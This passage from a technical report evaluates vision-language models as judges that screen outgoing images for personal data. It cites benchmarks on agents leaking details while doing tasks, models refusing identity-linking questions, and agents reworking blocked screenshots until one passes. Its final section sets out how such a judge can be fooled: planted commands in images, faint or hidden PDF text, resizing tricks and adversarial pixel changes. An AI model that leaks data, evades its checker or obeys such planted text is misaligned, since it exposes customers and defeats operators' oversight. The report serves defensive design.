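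The task also differed, in that the prompt listed the types of personal data and asked for every instance, whereas a verdict prompt may ask for a single word. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can process the right part of an image and still give the wrong answer. The study measured attention, the weight that each layer of a model gives to each part of its input. In the open models it examined, the deeper layers gave more weight to the region containing the evidence than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. In some cases the model declined to answer although the evidence was there.

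*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same fault in yes-or-no questions. In about 15% of 100 sampled failures of LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, attention was concentrated on the relevant object. For example, when asked whether an image contained a chair, the model attended to the chair but answered "No". An operator can reduce the risk by asking the judge to list what it found and having software derive the verdict from the list. If the list includes a customer's name, the software holds the file even if the model ends by labeling it safe.

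In LeakageBench, the models returned the text of each item along with its box. Searching that text for "Keller" could help settle the question by showing whether a model had found her name, regardless of where it placed the box. The published results include scores only for the boxes and types.

For *PriMobiBench*, Cen, Cong and colleagues (2026) planted 2,960 private details in phone screenshots from 16 apps and measured what share of them VLMs could extract. The highest success rate was 82.5%. The details covered 25 attributes, including health and personal preferences, so the task was broader than finding names and ticket numbers. But if a judge had the same recall on customer names, it would let through about one in six screenshots that showed a single customer's name.

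### Letting the model zoom in

Code Interpreter helped GPT-5.5 find more identifiers and draw better boxes around them. The number of critical identifiers without an overlapping box fell from about 148 to about 23, and the total left unprotected fell from 3,787 to 2,549. Protection improved least for linkage keys. Among pages containing linkage keys, Vijaya Kumar and colleagues found at least one exposed on 96.4%, down from 99.4%. For direct identifiers, the figure fell from 95.6% to 88.7%.

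Zooming also helps on harder images, though some models use it much better than others. *VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 questions about tiny details in crowded street views, documents, shelves and maps. In 99% of the questions, the marked target filled no more than 1% of the image. The researchers compared answers based on the whole image with answers from a model that could request crops.

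| Model | Whole image only | With crops | Crops per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.3% | 56.0% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.3% | 31.2% | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 8.3% | 11.4% | 1.6 |

The majority answer of three people was right 63% of the time. When Chen and colleagues replaced the crops with black rectangles, Gemini's accuracy fell to 12.0% and GPT-5.4's to 8.3%, so the improvement came from what the crops contained. GPT-5.4 requested three times as many crops as Gemini, but its accuracy improved less than half as much, which suggests that it often cropped the wrong areas.

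Zooming sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Adding crops corrected 129 of Gemini's earlier answers but made 15 right answers wrong. For GPT-5.4, it corrected 75 and made 20 wrong. A gateway can avoid losing an egress judge's correct findings this way by holding the file whenever either pass finds personal data, but this causes more false alarms.

These percentages do not measure how often models miss personal data. The questions were unusually hard because the researchers selected details that nobody could see at a glance. But each question also told the model what to look for, and an egress judge does not get that help, so tiling remains the safer default for dense screenshots.

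### Finding one line among many pages

The search gets harder when the model receives several pages at once. In *Found but Not Read*, Xia, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave small open models 16 page images from a document and asked a question whose answer was on one or two of them. The main model, Qwen3-VL-2B, answered 35.0% of the questions whose answer was on one page when it had only the images. Adding passages that an OCR program had extracted from the same pages raised this to 50.6%, and using the PDF's exact text instead raised it to 69.1%.

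The model could read most of this evidence but had trouble finding it. When Xia and colleagues added unenlarged crops of the passages from the page images, they got 92% of the gain that adding the exact text had produced. Drawing red boxes around the same passages on the full pages produced no gain. The problem was smaller in larger models, but an 8-billion-parameter version still gained 23 points from the exact text. The experiment did not include a frontier model, so the size of the effect on one is unknown.

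Adding all the OCR text from the 16 pages, in reading order, raised accuracy on single-page questions by 22.1 points, more than adding selected passages did. This is the most useful result for an egress judge, because the operator does not have to know which passages matter. On a second benchmark, extracted text raised accuracy by 8.5 points when the evidence was text but lowered it by 4.6 points when the evidence was a chart or figure. The judge should therefore receive the text in addition to the image.

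Older models showed the same pattern in longer documents. For *Document Haystack*, Huybrechts, Ronanki and colleagues (2025) planted sentences such as "The secret sport is 'basketball'" in financial reports and then asked models for the secret. Given page images, Amazon's Nova Lite found every planted sentence in 5-page documents but only 62.9% in 200-page ones. It found 89.9% when given the extracted text of the 200-page documents.

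Judging each page separately avoids this decline but makes false alarms more likely. If errors on different pages are independent, a judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless pages would stop about 28% of harmless 16-page documents. Page-by-page judging also can't connect a name on page 1 with a medical condition on page 9, so documents that spread one person's information across pages need another check on the combined text.

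A model may skip the small print even on a single page. *Hawkeye* (2026) presents a VLM trained to read barely legible text. In its hand-picked examples, versions without that training attend mainly to the largest print on a package or book cover, and on a dense back cover they repeat themselves or report that there is no text. In a screenshot of a ticket queue, the largest print is probably the name of the software rather than anyone's personal data.

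A transcript can have gaps too. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), an analysis of VLM transcriptions of historical Uruguayan documents, describes models that left out large parts of a page at the beginning, middle or end. Some began correctly and then repeated the same output, often after a long row of dots, which many paper forms have where people write their names. A fluent transcript with no personal data is therefore weak evidence that the page has none, unless the software also checks that the transcript covers every line.

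### ScreenLeak's tests on text and screenshots

App screens are closer to the helpdesk example than invoices and letters are. In *ScreenLeak*, Beaumont (2026) tested tools in May 2026 on three kinds of synthetic data: short strings of screen text, screenshots of programs such as Slack and Outlook, and records of agents at work.

Beaumont has a commercial interest in the results. Y Combinator's *screenpipe* lists him as the founder of screenpipe, a company whose software records what people do on their computers. An earlier version of the company's image redactor clearly won ScreenLeak's screenshot test. The company offers commercial licences for the redactor on the model's page, including for production use, although Beaumont writes that the benchmark is not a vendor pitch and that "we don't sell a redactor product on the back of this".

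The table shows the share of strings, screenshots and agent records in which nothing leaked, with 95% confidence intervals where Beaumont gives them.

| System | Text strings | Screenshots | Agent records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.0% (88.1–93.9) | 4.2% (2.1–8.1) | 20% (4–36) |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.7% (87.8–93.6) | 3.2% (1.5–6.7) | 64% (44–80) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.8% (84.1–91.0) | 2.1% (0.8–5.3) | 36% (16–56) |
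| screenpipe's own models | 80.9% (76.5–84.9) | 95.3% (91.2–97.5) | Not tested |
| Google Cloud DLP | 37.7% | 2.6% (1.1–6.0) | Not tested |
| Presidio | 35.4% | 0.5% (0.1–2.9) | Not tested |

Beaumont reports 422 strings for the text test alongside the results but 345 in the description of the method. The scores fit 345, because 313 out of 345 is 90.7% and no whole number out of 422 rounds to that figure. Perhaps only 345 of the strings contained personal data, but he does not explain the difference.

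The frontier models handled text well enough only for short passages. If errors are independent, a model that handles each string cleanly 91% of the time would completely redact a screenshot with ten such strings only 39% of the time, even if it read every character correctly.

The much lower screenshot scores measure localisation. A screenshot counted as clean only if the system had boxed every item with an IoU of at least 0.30, a lenient threshold. Beaumont concludes that the models "can't find PII in pixels at all", yet he also writes that they returned the right text and placed their boxes in roughly the right place. The models therefore seem to fail mostly at drawing the boxes, as in LeakageBench. Scores this low can also result from a mistake in converting coordinates between the resized and original images, so it would be worth checking the conversion first when repeating the test.

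Of the 221 screenshots, 190 contained personal data and 31 did not. Beaumont reports how often each system boxed harmless content, and every percentage matches a whole number out of 31. These figures therefore look like false-alarm rates on the 31 harmless screenshots, with 3 false alarms for Gemini, 7 for GPT-5.5 and 11 for Claude. If so, a gateway that blocked every image with a box would have stopped about a tenth to a third of the harmless screenshots, depending on the system. Because the sample is small, GPT-5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 40%.

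The detector's 95.3% score needs the most caution because its training and test images came from the same generator, with the same page templates and pools of names and email addresses, although no image appeared in both sets. Beaumont calls the score an upper bound and expects a smaller lead on real screens. Zhao's shopping-page detector did worse on layouts from companies outside its training data. screenpipe now reports 98.9% for a newer version, with the same warning. It adds that the model is "not a security boundary" because someone who knows about it can design a layout that evades it.

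### Models that repeat what they can recognise

In the third test, Beaumont used 25 records of agents carrying out tasks over several steps. He planted four invented personal details in the screen content of each record, then asked each model for a brief summary or next step. GPT-5.5 repeated at least one detail in 9 records, Claude in 16 and Gemini in 20. The models repeated people's names between 50% and 83% of the time but did not repeat API keys, the passwords that programs use to connect to services.

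The same three models had found the personal data in 88% to 91% of the text strings when that was their task. The ranking is uncertain because there were only 25 records, and the intervals for GPT-5.5 and Claude overlap. Some of the repeated names may also have been legitimate, since a useful summary of a customer's request often has to include the customer's name. Even so, the result shows that a model that can recognise personal data may still repeat it while doing another task.

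Larger tests of agents had similar results. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, found that 12 of 15 agents disclosed inappropriate information in more than half of the test scenarios. One common cause was that the information was next to the agent's target on the screen, as Keller's row is next to the overlapping columns. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) reports that agents were worse at protecting images than text. GPT-4o's leakage rate was 90.4% for images and 43.7% for text, and the newer GPT-5's rate for images was still 56.9%.

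None of these agents had the sole job of checking a file before release, so their leakage rates don't measure how often an egress judge would miss personal data. The rates are still a reason to separate that check from the agent's main task. The agent that took the helpdesk screenshot was looking for a layout fault, and that would remain its main task even if it were told to "be careful with personal data". A separate request can contain only the finished message, its destination and the rule, and ask for a list of every person the file exposes. This is closer to the conditions under which the models performed well.

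## When an exposure is permitted, and what the image cannot tell

A judge cannot decide whether an image may be sent just from a complete list of the people and details in it. Suppose an agent emails an image of a staff directory, showing each employee's name, photograph and private mobile number, to the personnel office, which needs all three to print badges and update its contact records. The employees would probably not object. If the agent posts the same image on a public forum, it exposes every employee. The image is identical in both cases, so better reading or localisation would not help a judge tell them apart.

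### Five facts about a transfer

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity explains the difference. It holds that a transfer of information respects privacy if it follows the social norms of its context. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of how language models handle information that concerns several people, summarizes the factors the theory considers: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the conditions of the transfer. The table lists these for the directory.

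| Parameter | Email to the personnel office | Post on a public forum |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | An office manager, through the agent | The same manager, through the agent |
| Recipient | Two personnel clerks | Anyone with a browser |
| Subject | The employees | The employees |
| Type of information | Names, photographs, private mobile numbers | Names, photographs, private mobile numbers |
| Condition of transfer | Employees gave their details for staff administration, which covers this use | Employees gave their details for staff administration, which does not cover this use |

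Only the recipient and the condition change, and the image shows neither. Research on how people feel about sharing pictures fits the theory. Blind and visually impaired participants in *Are You Comfortable Sharing It?* (2026) were consistently more comfortable sharing images with family and friends than with strangers. *More than Meets the Eye* (2025) cites earlier evidence that intention, relationships and setting often matter more than the objects in a picture.

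Contextual integrity is a theory of social norms and does not replace data protection law. A transfer that everyone expects may still lack a legal basis, so an operator's policy has to satisfy both the norms and the law.

### What the judge has to be told

The judge needs at least five facts that the pixels cannot supply.

| Fact | Why the image leaves it open | Where software can get it |
|---|---|---|
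| Destination | The directory looks the same in an email and in a forum post | The actual addresses and access settings |
| Task | A phone number may be the purpose of the message or an accident of the screenshot | The user's original request |
| Whose data the user may share | A manager may be responsible for one team's details but not another's | The company's access records |
| Consent | A smiling photograph does not show that its subject agreed to publication | A record that names the detail and the destination |
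| Public role | A name may belong to a press officer or to a customer | A list of the company's public contacts |

The agent is a poor source for most of these facts because it may assume that the user has permission, or describe a mailing list as "the team" when the list includes outside contractors. If a message has several recipients, the judge should apply the rule for the least trusted one. A public role permits exposing only some details, such as a press officer's name and work number, but not her home address.

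Goel and Gurevych had a language model, Qwen-3.6-35B, redact three agents' messages before sending, without telling it what each message was for. The share of messages that leaked something fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share that contained everything the recipient needed fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. Three changes to the agents' own instructions, one of which made the agent first write down the recipient and the norms for that recipient, brought leakage to between 12.5% and 15.4% and made the messages more complete. The comparison is imperfect because the filter was also a different model from the agents, and the agents worked from text descriptions of the screen, but it still suggests that a judge that doesn't know the task will remove too much.

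A model may not take the recipient into account even when it has been given the recipient's identity. In 24 scenarios where the content suited one recipient but not another, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 12.5% of the cases it attempted, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 45.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all of them.

### A short policy and how a judge would apply it

An operator can write norms in terms of the same five parameters. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) gives a text model norms of this kind, for instance that a professor may send a student's attendance record to graduate schools with the student's consent. A policy for the company in the running example could be this short:

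1. Hold the file if the destination is unknown or any text in the image is unreadable.
2. Inside the company, allow personal data that the recipient needs for the stated task.
3. Outside the company, allow a detail only if a consent record covers that detail and that destination, or if the person has a public role and the detail belongs to it.
4. If a detail fails rule 2 or 3 and the task does not need it, redact it and judge the new copy.
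5. If a detail fails and the task does need it, hold the file for a person to decide.

The VLM lists every person and detail in the image and labels each one as necessary or unnecessary for the task. Ordinary software looks up the destination, consent records and public contacts, then applies the rules in order.

For the email to the personnel office, the software finds that both addresses belong to personnel clerks. The task is to print badges and update contact records, which requires the names, photographs and numbers, so rule 2 allows the file.

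Suppose the user has asked the agent to tell forum readers whom to contact with press enquiries, and the agent attaches the whole directory. Rule 3 allows the press officer's name and nothing else, since her mobile number is private and no consent record covers her photograph. The task doesn't need the other details, so rule 4 requires redacting them. That leaves one name on a mostly black page, and the agent would do better to type the name into the post.

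The helpdesk screenshot on the public bug tracker also fails rule 3. Maria Keller has not consented, and nobody needs her name, ticket number, employer or date to see that two columns overlap. The software masks them along with the helpdesk worker's photograph, and the judge checks the result.

If the agent sends that screenshot to the support team's private tracker instead, rule 2 still requires redaction, because the developers don't need Keller's details to fix the columns. Some operators will find this too strict. They could change rule 2 to allow anything that every recipient can already open in the helpdesk system. Software can check that against access records, whereas deciding what a recipient "needs" depends on the model's opinion.

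### Faces

A VLM can detect that a row contains a photograph of a person without identifying the person. This is enough to decide the case when the destination is public, because no consent record can match an unidentified face. The photograph therefore fails rule 3, and the software masks it.

The judge needs to know who is in a picture only when somebody wants an exception, for example because the person agreed to appear. It can then take the name from a caption, or a reviewer can supply it. Face recognition against a staff database would also work, but the company would have to process biometric data, which the GDPR restricts more tightly than ordinary personal data.

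Asking only whether a face is present also reduces the risk of a refusal. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MultiPriv*, tested more than 50 VLMs and found that on average they refused 4% of questions about recognising direct identifiers such as faces and names, and 7.9% of questions that required matching known details to the right person. Some models refused far more often, including GPT-5, which refused about 45% of all questions that involved linking details to a person. An operator who wants a model to do more than report a face should first check the provider's current terms on identifying people.

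Models also treat well-known and obscure people differently. *PII-VisBench* (Shahariar, Al Nazi et al., 2026) put 4,000 questions to 18 open VLMs about 200 people, grouped by how much information about them is online. When the models did not refuse, 9.10% of their answers about highly visible people disclosed personal data, compared with 5.34% for people with low visibility. The models also refused more often as visibility fell. They may be more cautious about private individuals, or they may have less to disclose about them.

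Tests of an egress judge should use photographs of ordinary people, because a model that recognises a film star may fail to recognise a helpdesk worker. That failure is not evidence that the worker's photograph is anonymous.

### Details that identify someone in combination

If a redaction tool masks only Keller's name and ticket number, her employer and the date she wrote in may still identify her. MultiPriv is the broadest test of how well VLMs connect such scattered details. Sun and colleagues invented 40 people and gave each a written profile and ten images, linked by details such as a face, a name or an address.

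Four of the nine tasks test perception: recognising direct identifiers, recognising indirect ones, extracting their content and drawing boxes around them. In the other five, which test linking, the model has to decide whether different images concern the same person, infer one detail from another, follow a chain of clues, match known details to the right person, and connect text with images. The table gives average scores on the linking tasks.

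| Model | Refused | Score on all questions | Score on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 1% | 87% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% | 83% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 56% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 45% | 46% | 91% |

GPT-5 had the lowest overall score of the four, but it was about as accurate as the others when it answered. Its refusal rate on the linking questions rose from 30% at low reasoning effort to 68% at high effort. At medium effort, it refused 56% of the questions in Chinese and 43% in English, so an operator should test the judge in every language its instructions use.

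The ability to link details could help a judge notice that a job title, a town and a date point to one person, but it could also help a reader work out who that person is. The reader has an advantage because he can choose an open model that rarely refuses and combine the image with anything else he finds online. An operator should therefore assume that some readers can make connections that the judge refuses to make. Asking the judge whether the remaining details could single someone out, without asking who, may avoid some refusals.

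Every question in MultiPriv specified what to connect, so high linking scores do not mean that a model would notice a risky combination unprompted. The model also has to find the details before it can link them, and scores for this were much lower. On recognising direct identifiers in English, GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.43 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.78. The profiles are synthetic and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the numbers may not apply to current models and real documents.

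A combination can also build up across several files. An agent might post Keller's employer in one screenshot and the date in another, and a judge that receives each file alone would have little reason to flag either. Supplying the earlier posts from the same thread would let the judge check the files together.

### How well models judge context

*MPCI-Bench* comes closest to the directory example. It contains 1,026 pairs of cases, and each pair uses a single image that is appropriate to share in one case and inappropriate in the other. The researchers described every case as a list of the five parameters, as a six-sentence story, and as a record of an agent's work up to the point of sending. They then asked models whether sharing would be appropriate.

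The published precision and recall are calculated with "appropriate to share" as the positive answer, the reverse of this report's usage, so the table converts them into the errors that matter to a judge.

| Description of the case | GPT-5: improper shares passed | GPT-5: proper shares stopped | GPT-4o: improper shares passed | GPT-4o: proper shares stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five parameters | 1.4% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 6.9% |
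| Story | 5.6% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 30.1% |
| Agent's record | 15.8% | 4.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% |

Both models judged the bare parameters well, but those cases may be too easy. In a sample improper case, the condition of transfer is "Evaluative reuse without subject awareness or consent", which reveals the answer. The stories add a reason the image would be useful, and the agent's record places the decision in the middle of an unfinished task. GPT-5 approved about 11 times as many improper shares with the record as with the parameters. This is another reason to keep the judge's request separate from the agent's history.

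The models leaked far more when they had to act instead of judge, as the previous section reported for GPT-4o and GPT-5. A prompt that made the model check the transfer against contextual norms before acting cut image leakage from 82.1% to 29.6% for Mistral Large 3 and from 80.0% to 13.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B, and both models still shared at least 90% of the images they should have shared. But the prompt included the condition of transfer, so an operator would need a reliable record of that condition to get the same benefit.

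A general policy helps much less when the model has to work out the context from the picture. The benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* tests how precisely a model should state where a photograph was taken. An exact answer may be appropriate for a famous landmark, and no answer for a private home. In *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave four small open VLMs a fixed privacy policy for this task. Accuracy changed by less than 5 points for every model. Llama 3.2 became more reticent but no better at judging how much to disclose. The share of its answers that disclosed too much fell from 40.7% to 23.9%, but the share that disclosed too little rose from 20.6% to 40.7%.

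The models' errors came partly from failing to use information already present in their internal activations. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's activations just before it answered. The classifier predicted the right level of disclosure 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 28% to 47% for the models' own answers. Even the classifier is too unreliable for deciding what to release.

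More specific rules did better in a test on screenshots. In *MaskClaw*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built 832 synthetic screenshots and chose a correct decision for each: allow, mask or ask the user. The system received the task, the app, the recipient and the user's role, and the same content could call for different decisions in different roles. The first row of the table uses the 438 cases in which masking was correct.

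| System | Correct decisions | "Ask" cases recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Always mask | 52.6% | 0% |
| Fixed text patterns | 55.7% | 0% |
| Local VLM without written rules | 53.3% | 11.3% |
| Local VLM with written rules | 71.7% | 37.7% |
| Cloud VLM with full context, no written rules | 16.6% | 97.1% |

Without written rules, the local VLM did about as well as a program that masks everything, even though it was given the task and the recipient. The cloud VLM prompted the user about nearly every screenshot. Context therefore seems to help mainly when the model also has rules for applying it. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the researchers appear to have supplied both the rules and the correct decisions. Even with the rules, more than a quarter of the decisions were wrong, often because the system retrieved a related rule for a different recipient or role.

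### Contextual rules or a fixed list

An operator could avoid these difficulties with a fixed list of data types that may never leave the company in an image. An auditor could check any decision by comparing the file with the list. The list would have no exception for consent, so the agent could not get around it by claiming that Keller had consented. Two findings give this argument some support. In MPCI-Bench, improper shares rose when the model had the agent's record, and Shahariar and colleagues found that rewording a request can expose failures in a model's privacy protections.

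A fixed list would wrongly stop the directory from reaching the personnel office, and it can also miss exposures. Tsaprazlis and colleagues built their taxonomy from European and Californian privacy law but deliberately left out combinations of details. In the MaskClaw test, fixed patterns let through 28.3% of the screenshots that needed masking. Written contextual rules let through at most 19.6%, which includes cases where the system asked the user first.

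A contextual policy can keep much of the list's advantage in auditing if its rules are explicit. Each rule in MaskClaw specifies its scope, the visible evidence that triggers it, the resulting action, its priority over other rules and the reason for it. The model judges whether the screen needs masking and whether it needs confirmation. Software then asks if confirmation is needed, masks if only masking is needed, and otherwise allows the exposure. A reviewer can see which rule produced a bad decision, although the model may still have chosen the wrong rule.

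The best choice between a fixed list and contextual rules probably depends on the destination. For a public forum or bug tracker, a fixed list with a few exceptions recorded in advance seems right, because the sender can't control who reads the post or reliably retract it. Inside the company, contextual rules are more useful, because a fixed list would constantly interrupt routine work and a mistake reaches fewer people. In either setting, the agent's own account of the context should only be able to make a verdict stricter. Relaxing a verdict should require facts from the company's records.

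## Hostile images and instructions hidden in them

The misses described so far were accidents, but someone can also prepare an image to mislead the judge. Much of what an egress judge inspects comes from other people. A screenshot of the ticket queue contains sentences that customers typed, and the VLM receives them in the same picture as the layout fault. If a customer has written that automated reviewers should approve the page, the model may follow that instruction. This is prompt injection, which means placing text in the material a model inspects so that the model treats it as an instruction. An attacker can also mislead a model without words, by changing the image's pixels.

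### Where a hostile image can come from

A third party controls only part of the image. Anyone who can file a ticket, send an email or publish a web page can put words into a screenshot that an agent takes later, but they usually don't know the judge's instruction and can't observe its answers. An attacker who has already used text on a web page to make the agent send customer data outside may add a second message for the judge to the same page, in order to complete the theft. Another motive is to make the judge block harmless files until the company turns it off.

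A user who wants to get a file past the model controls everything in the file, often knows the company's rule, and can try again after a refusal. Most such users are probably impatient rather than malicious.

An agent that composes the image controls every pixel, the file name and the message. If the gateway explains why it blocked a screenshot, even an agent that intends no harm may keep changing the screenshot until a version passes, because it is trying to finish its task. The worst case is an agent that has already obeyed a third party's text, because the third party then controls the file through the agent.

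*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) treats documents supplied by the user and content fetched from outside as equally untrusted, because software generally can't verify who wrote a document. It still treats the user's own request as trusted. An egress judge can't always trust that request, so it should take instructions only from the operator and use the request only as evidence about the task.

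### Readable text addressed to the judge

The simplest hostile image contains a legible command. For *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted commands in 191 documents, gave them to six models as page images, and asked an ordinary question about each document. The system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, included a direction to treat the document as untrusted. The table shows how often the models carried out the planted command anyway.

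| Model | Added a line to the answer | Reformatted the answer | Replaced the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.0% | 11.4% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0% | 0% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 47.3% | 59.8% | 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.6% | 6.7% | 0% |

Replacing the answer is closest to what an attacker wants from a judge. Five of the models almost never did it, but Qwen usually did. Gemini had the opposite weakness, so a test with only one kind of command can make a vulnerable model look safe. The replacement in this experiment was an odd phrase that no user would expect. A model might be easier to push towards "allow", since a judge's own instructions permit that answer.

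Models generally obey commands in images less often than the same commands in text. Zhang and colleagues tested ten models and found this in nearly every comparison where the text attack worked at all. They attribute the difference to training that teaches models to follow instructions mainly through text. The difference may not last if models are also trained to follow instructions in images. When Zhang's team trained three open models on harmless instructions presented as images, attacks through images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. Training a model to operate software from screenshots could have a similar effect.

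A persistent attacker also succeeds much more often than a fixed set of attack texts. Zhang and colleagues pooled attacks found by two automated methods and by seven experts who worked for 144 hours in total, and counted a case as a failure if any attack in the pool succeeded. The attacks tried to make an agent take an unwanted action, and the figures below are for text that software had rendered as an image.

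| Model | Seven fixed texts, all tasks | Pooled attacks, banking tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 7.7% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 12.3% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 49.2% | 97.8% |

The columns cover different tasks, so the difference isn't due to persistence alone. Still, a model that resists every fixed text in a test can fail against someone who keeps trying. Liu and colleagues found the same on a smaller scale. They put up to eight different commands in each document, each on its own page, and at least one reformatting command worked on Qwen in each of the 60 test documents.

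Knowing the question helps the attacker too. On Qwen, commands that repeated the user's question succeeded 18 to 30 percentage points more often than generic ones. An egress judge is given much the same question about every file, so an insider could easily learn or guess it.

Hostile text is more effective when it is easier to read. Increasing the font size from 20 to 32, or the page width from 704 to 1,280 pixels, raised the success of replacement commands on Qwen by more than 25 points. Shrinking the image would be a poor defence, since the judge would then miss Maria Keller's name.

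### Text that people hardly notice

Hostile text can be small, faint, or so well matched to the page that a reviewer takes it for part of the design. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark of tools that detect prompt injection against web agents, includes an attack of this kind. When that attack contained explicit instructions, the best text detectors did better than the best image detectors. But text detectors missed almost all of the pop-up windows, while GPT-4o, given the screenshot and asked to look for injection, caught 75% of them.

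PDFs add another route for hidden instructions, because the providers' services also give the model the extracted text. White letters on a white page may then reach the judge as ordinary text, and models are more likely to obey instructions in that form. Searching the extracted text with separate software is therefore safer than adding it to the judge's request.

Resizing an image can also change what it appears to show. The judge might receive a small copy that looks harmless while the recipient opens a large one that shows a customer's name. Or a command could be legible only in the small copy, so a reviewer who opened the original would find nothing wrong.

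### Small changes to the pixels

Some attacks change a model's output by altering an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. In *AVERT*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured four sets of such attacks on four open VLMs. Without a defence, the attacks produced the attacker's chosen output in 86% to 90% of cases on average. The attacker had full access to the models' internals, which outsiders don't have for a commercial model.

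*VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) shows that an attack's measured success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Liu and Lao tested prepared images on four open VLMs and compared 6,615 pairs of answers. The images disturbed 66.4% of the answers, but the attacker's content appeared in any form in only 0.76%, mostly with screenshots and documents. The low figure is less reassuring for a judge that answers in one word than for a chatbot, because a disturbance alone might turn "hold" into "allow".

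*On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring an attack on a release verdict. The researchers had two open VLMs score the safety of 750 unsafe images from 0 to 100, using five methods. They then made small pixel changes designed to raise the scores, again with full access to the models.

| Scoring method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before and after | LLaVA-1.5-7B, before and after |
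|---|---|---|
| Several general safety questions | 32 → 60 | 40 → 65 |
| One question about harmful content | 46 → 86 | 62 → 83 |
| Safety rules split into conditions | 82 → 99 | 60 → 61 |
| Short scoring prompt | 28 → 83 | 78 → 80 |
| Detailed policy prompt | 11 → 55 | 71 → 77 |

LLaVA's scores rose less with the last three methods, but with two of them it had already given the unsafe images high scores. Qwen was vulnerable however the researchers asked the question, so rewording it is unlikely to be an adequate defence. The images were unsafe because they contained violent or otherwise harmful content, and a model judging personal data might react differently.

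Printing a harmless scene description across the picture changed Qwen's scores by −6 to +4 points. The text contained no instructions to the judge, so this result is weak evidence of how embedded instructions would affect the scores.

Attacks prepared on one model often lose their effect on another. On a related task, scoring image quality, image changes prepared on Qwen raised GPT-5's scores by 0.7 points or less. A shift that small would rarely alter a verdict, though Wang, Pang and colleagues present it as a successful deception of commercial models. An operator who uses a well-known open model as the judge has more reason to worry, because anyone can download the same model and prepare images on it.

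### VisualLeakBench and reading aloud on request

*VisualLeakBench* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models on 1,000 synthetic images and 50 real screenshots, in two equal tracks. In one track, each image contained a harmful request, and the researchers asked the model to transcribe the text. The model failed if it repeated the harmful words without refusing.

The other track used pictures of sticky notes, each with one invented detail such as a password, phone number or US social security number. In the accompanying message, the sender claimed that the note was their own and that they couldn't read the handwriting. The model failed if its answer contained the complete detail, even if it added a warning. The researchers then repeated this track with a defensive system prompt. The first three columns of figures are for synthetic images, and the last two are for real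 screenshots.

| Model | Harmful text repeated | Personal data disclosed | Disclosed with defensive prompt | Real: disclosed | Real: disclosed with defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 14.2% | 74.4% | 2.2% | 44% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.2% | 38.2% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 78.6% | 60.6% | 60.6% | 50% | 0% |
| Grok-4 | 20.6% | 20.4% | 0% | 16% | 0% |

Claude refused most of the harmful text but disclosed the most personal data. In 331 of its 372 disclosures, it gave the detail and then warned about sharing it. GPT-5.2 was more selective, disclosing every date of birth and 86% of phone numbers but only 1.4% of social security numbers.

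The defensive prompt had no measurable effect on Gemini with synthetic notes, yet it worked on real screenshots and on the same kind of data sent as plain text. Wang, Tang and colleagues conclude that the sticky-note design made the prompt ineffective. The rate stayed at 60.6%, which would also be expected if the prompt had failed to reach the model in that run, so the experiment is worth repeating. The real screenshots are too few to settle the question, because with no disclosures in 24 usable images, Gemini's true rate could still be as high as 14%.

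VisualLeakBench measures whether models transcribe personal data on request, not how well they judge whether a file may go out. An egress judge has to read a phone number correctly and report it to the gateway. Claude's warnings suggest that it usually recognised the data as sensitive, which a judge also needs to do. Grok's low leak rate may partly reflect poor reading. In one published example, it dropped digits from a social security number, and the scoring counted that as safe. The ranking of the four models therefore doesn't predict which would make the best judge.

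The results show that the wording and the type of image strongly affect a model's behaviour. When a request from a supposed data owner replaced the handwriting story, Claude's disclosure rate on a smaller sample fell from 86.5% to 38.5%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 36.5% to 53.1%. Operators should test any defensive instruction they write on the kinds of screenshot their own company handles.

Because Claude tends to disclose first, the gateway should return only the judge's verdict to the agent. An explanation such as "this image exposes the following number" contains the number, so the gateway should protect the explanation as it would the original file.

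### Telling the judge how to read and answer

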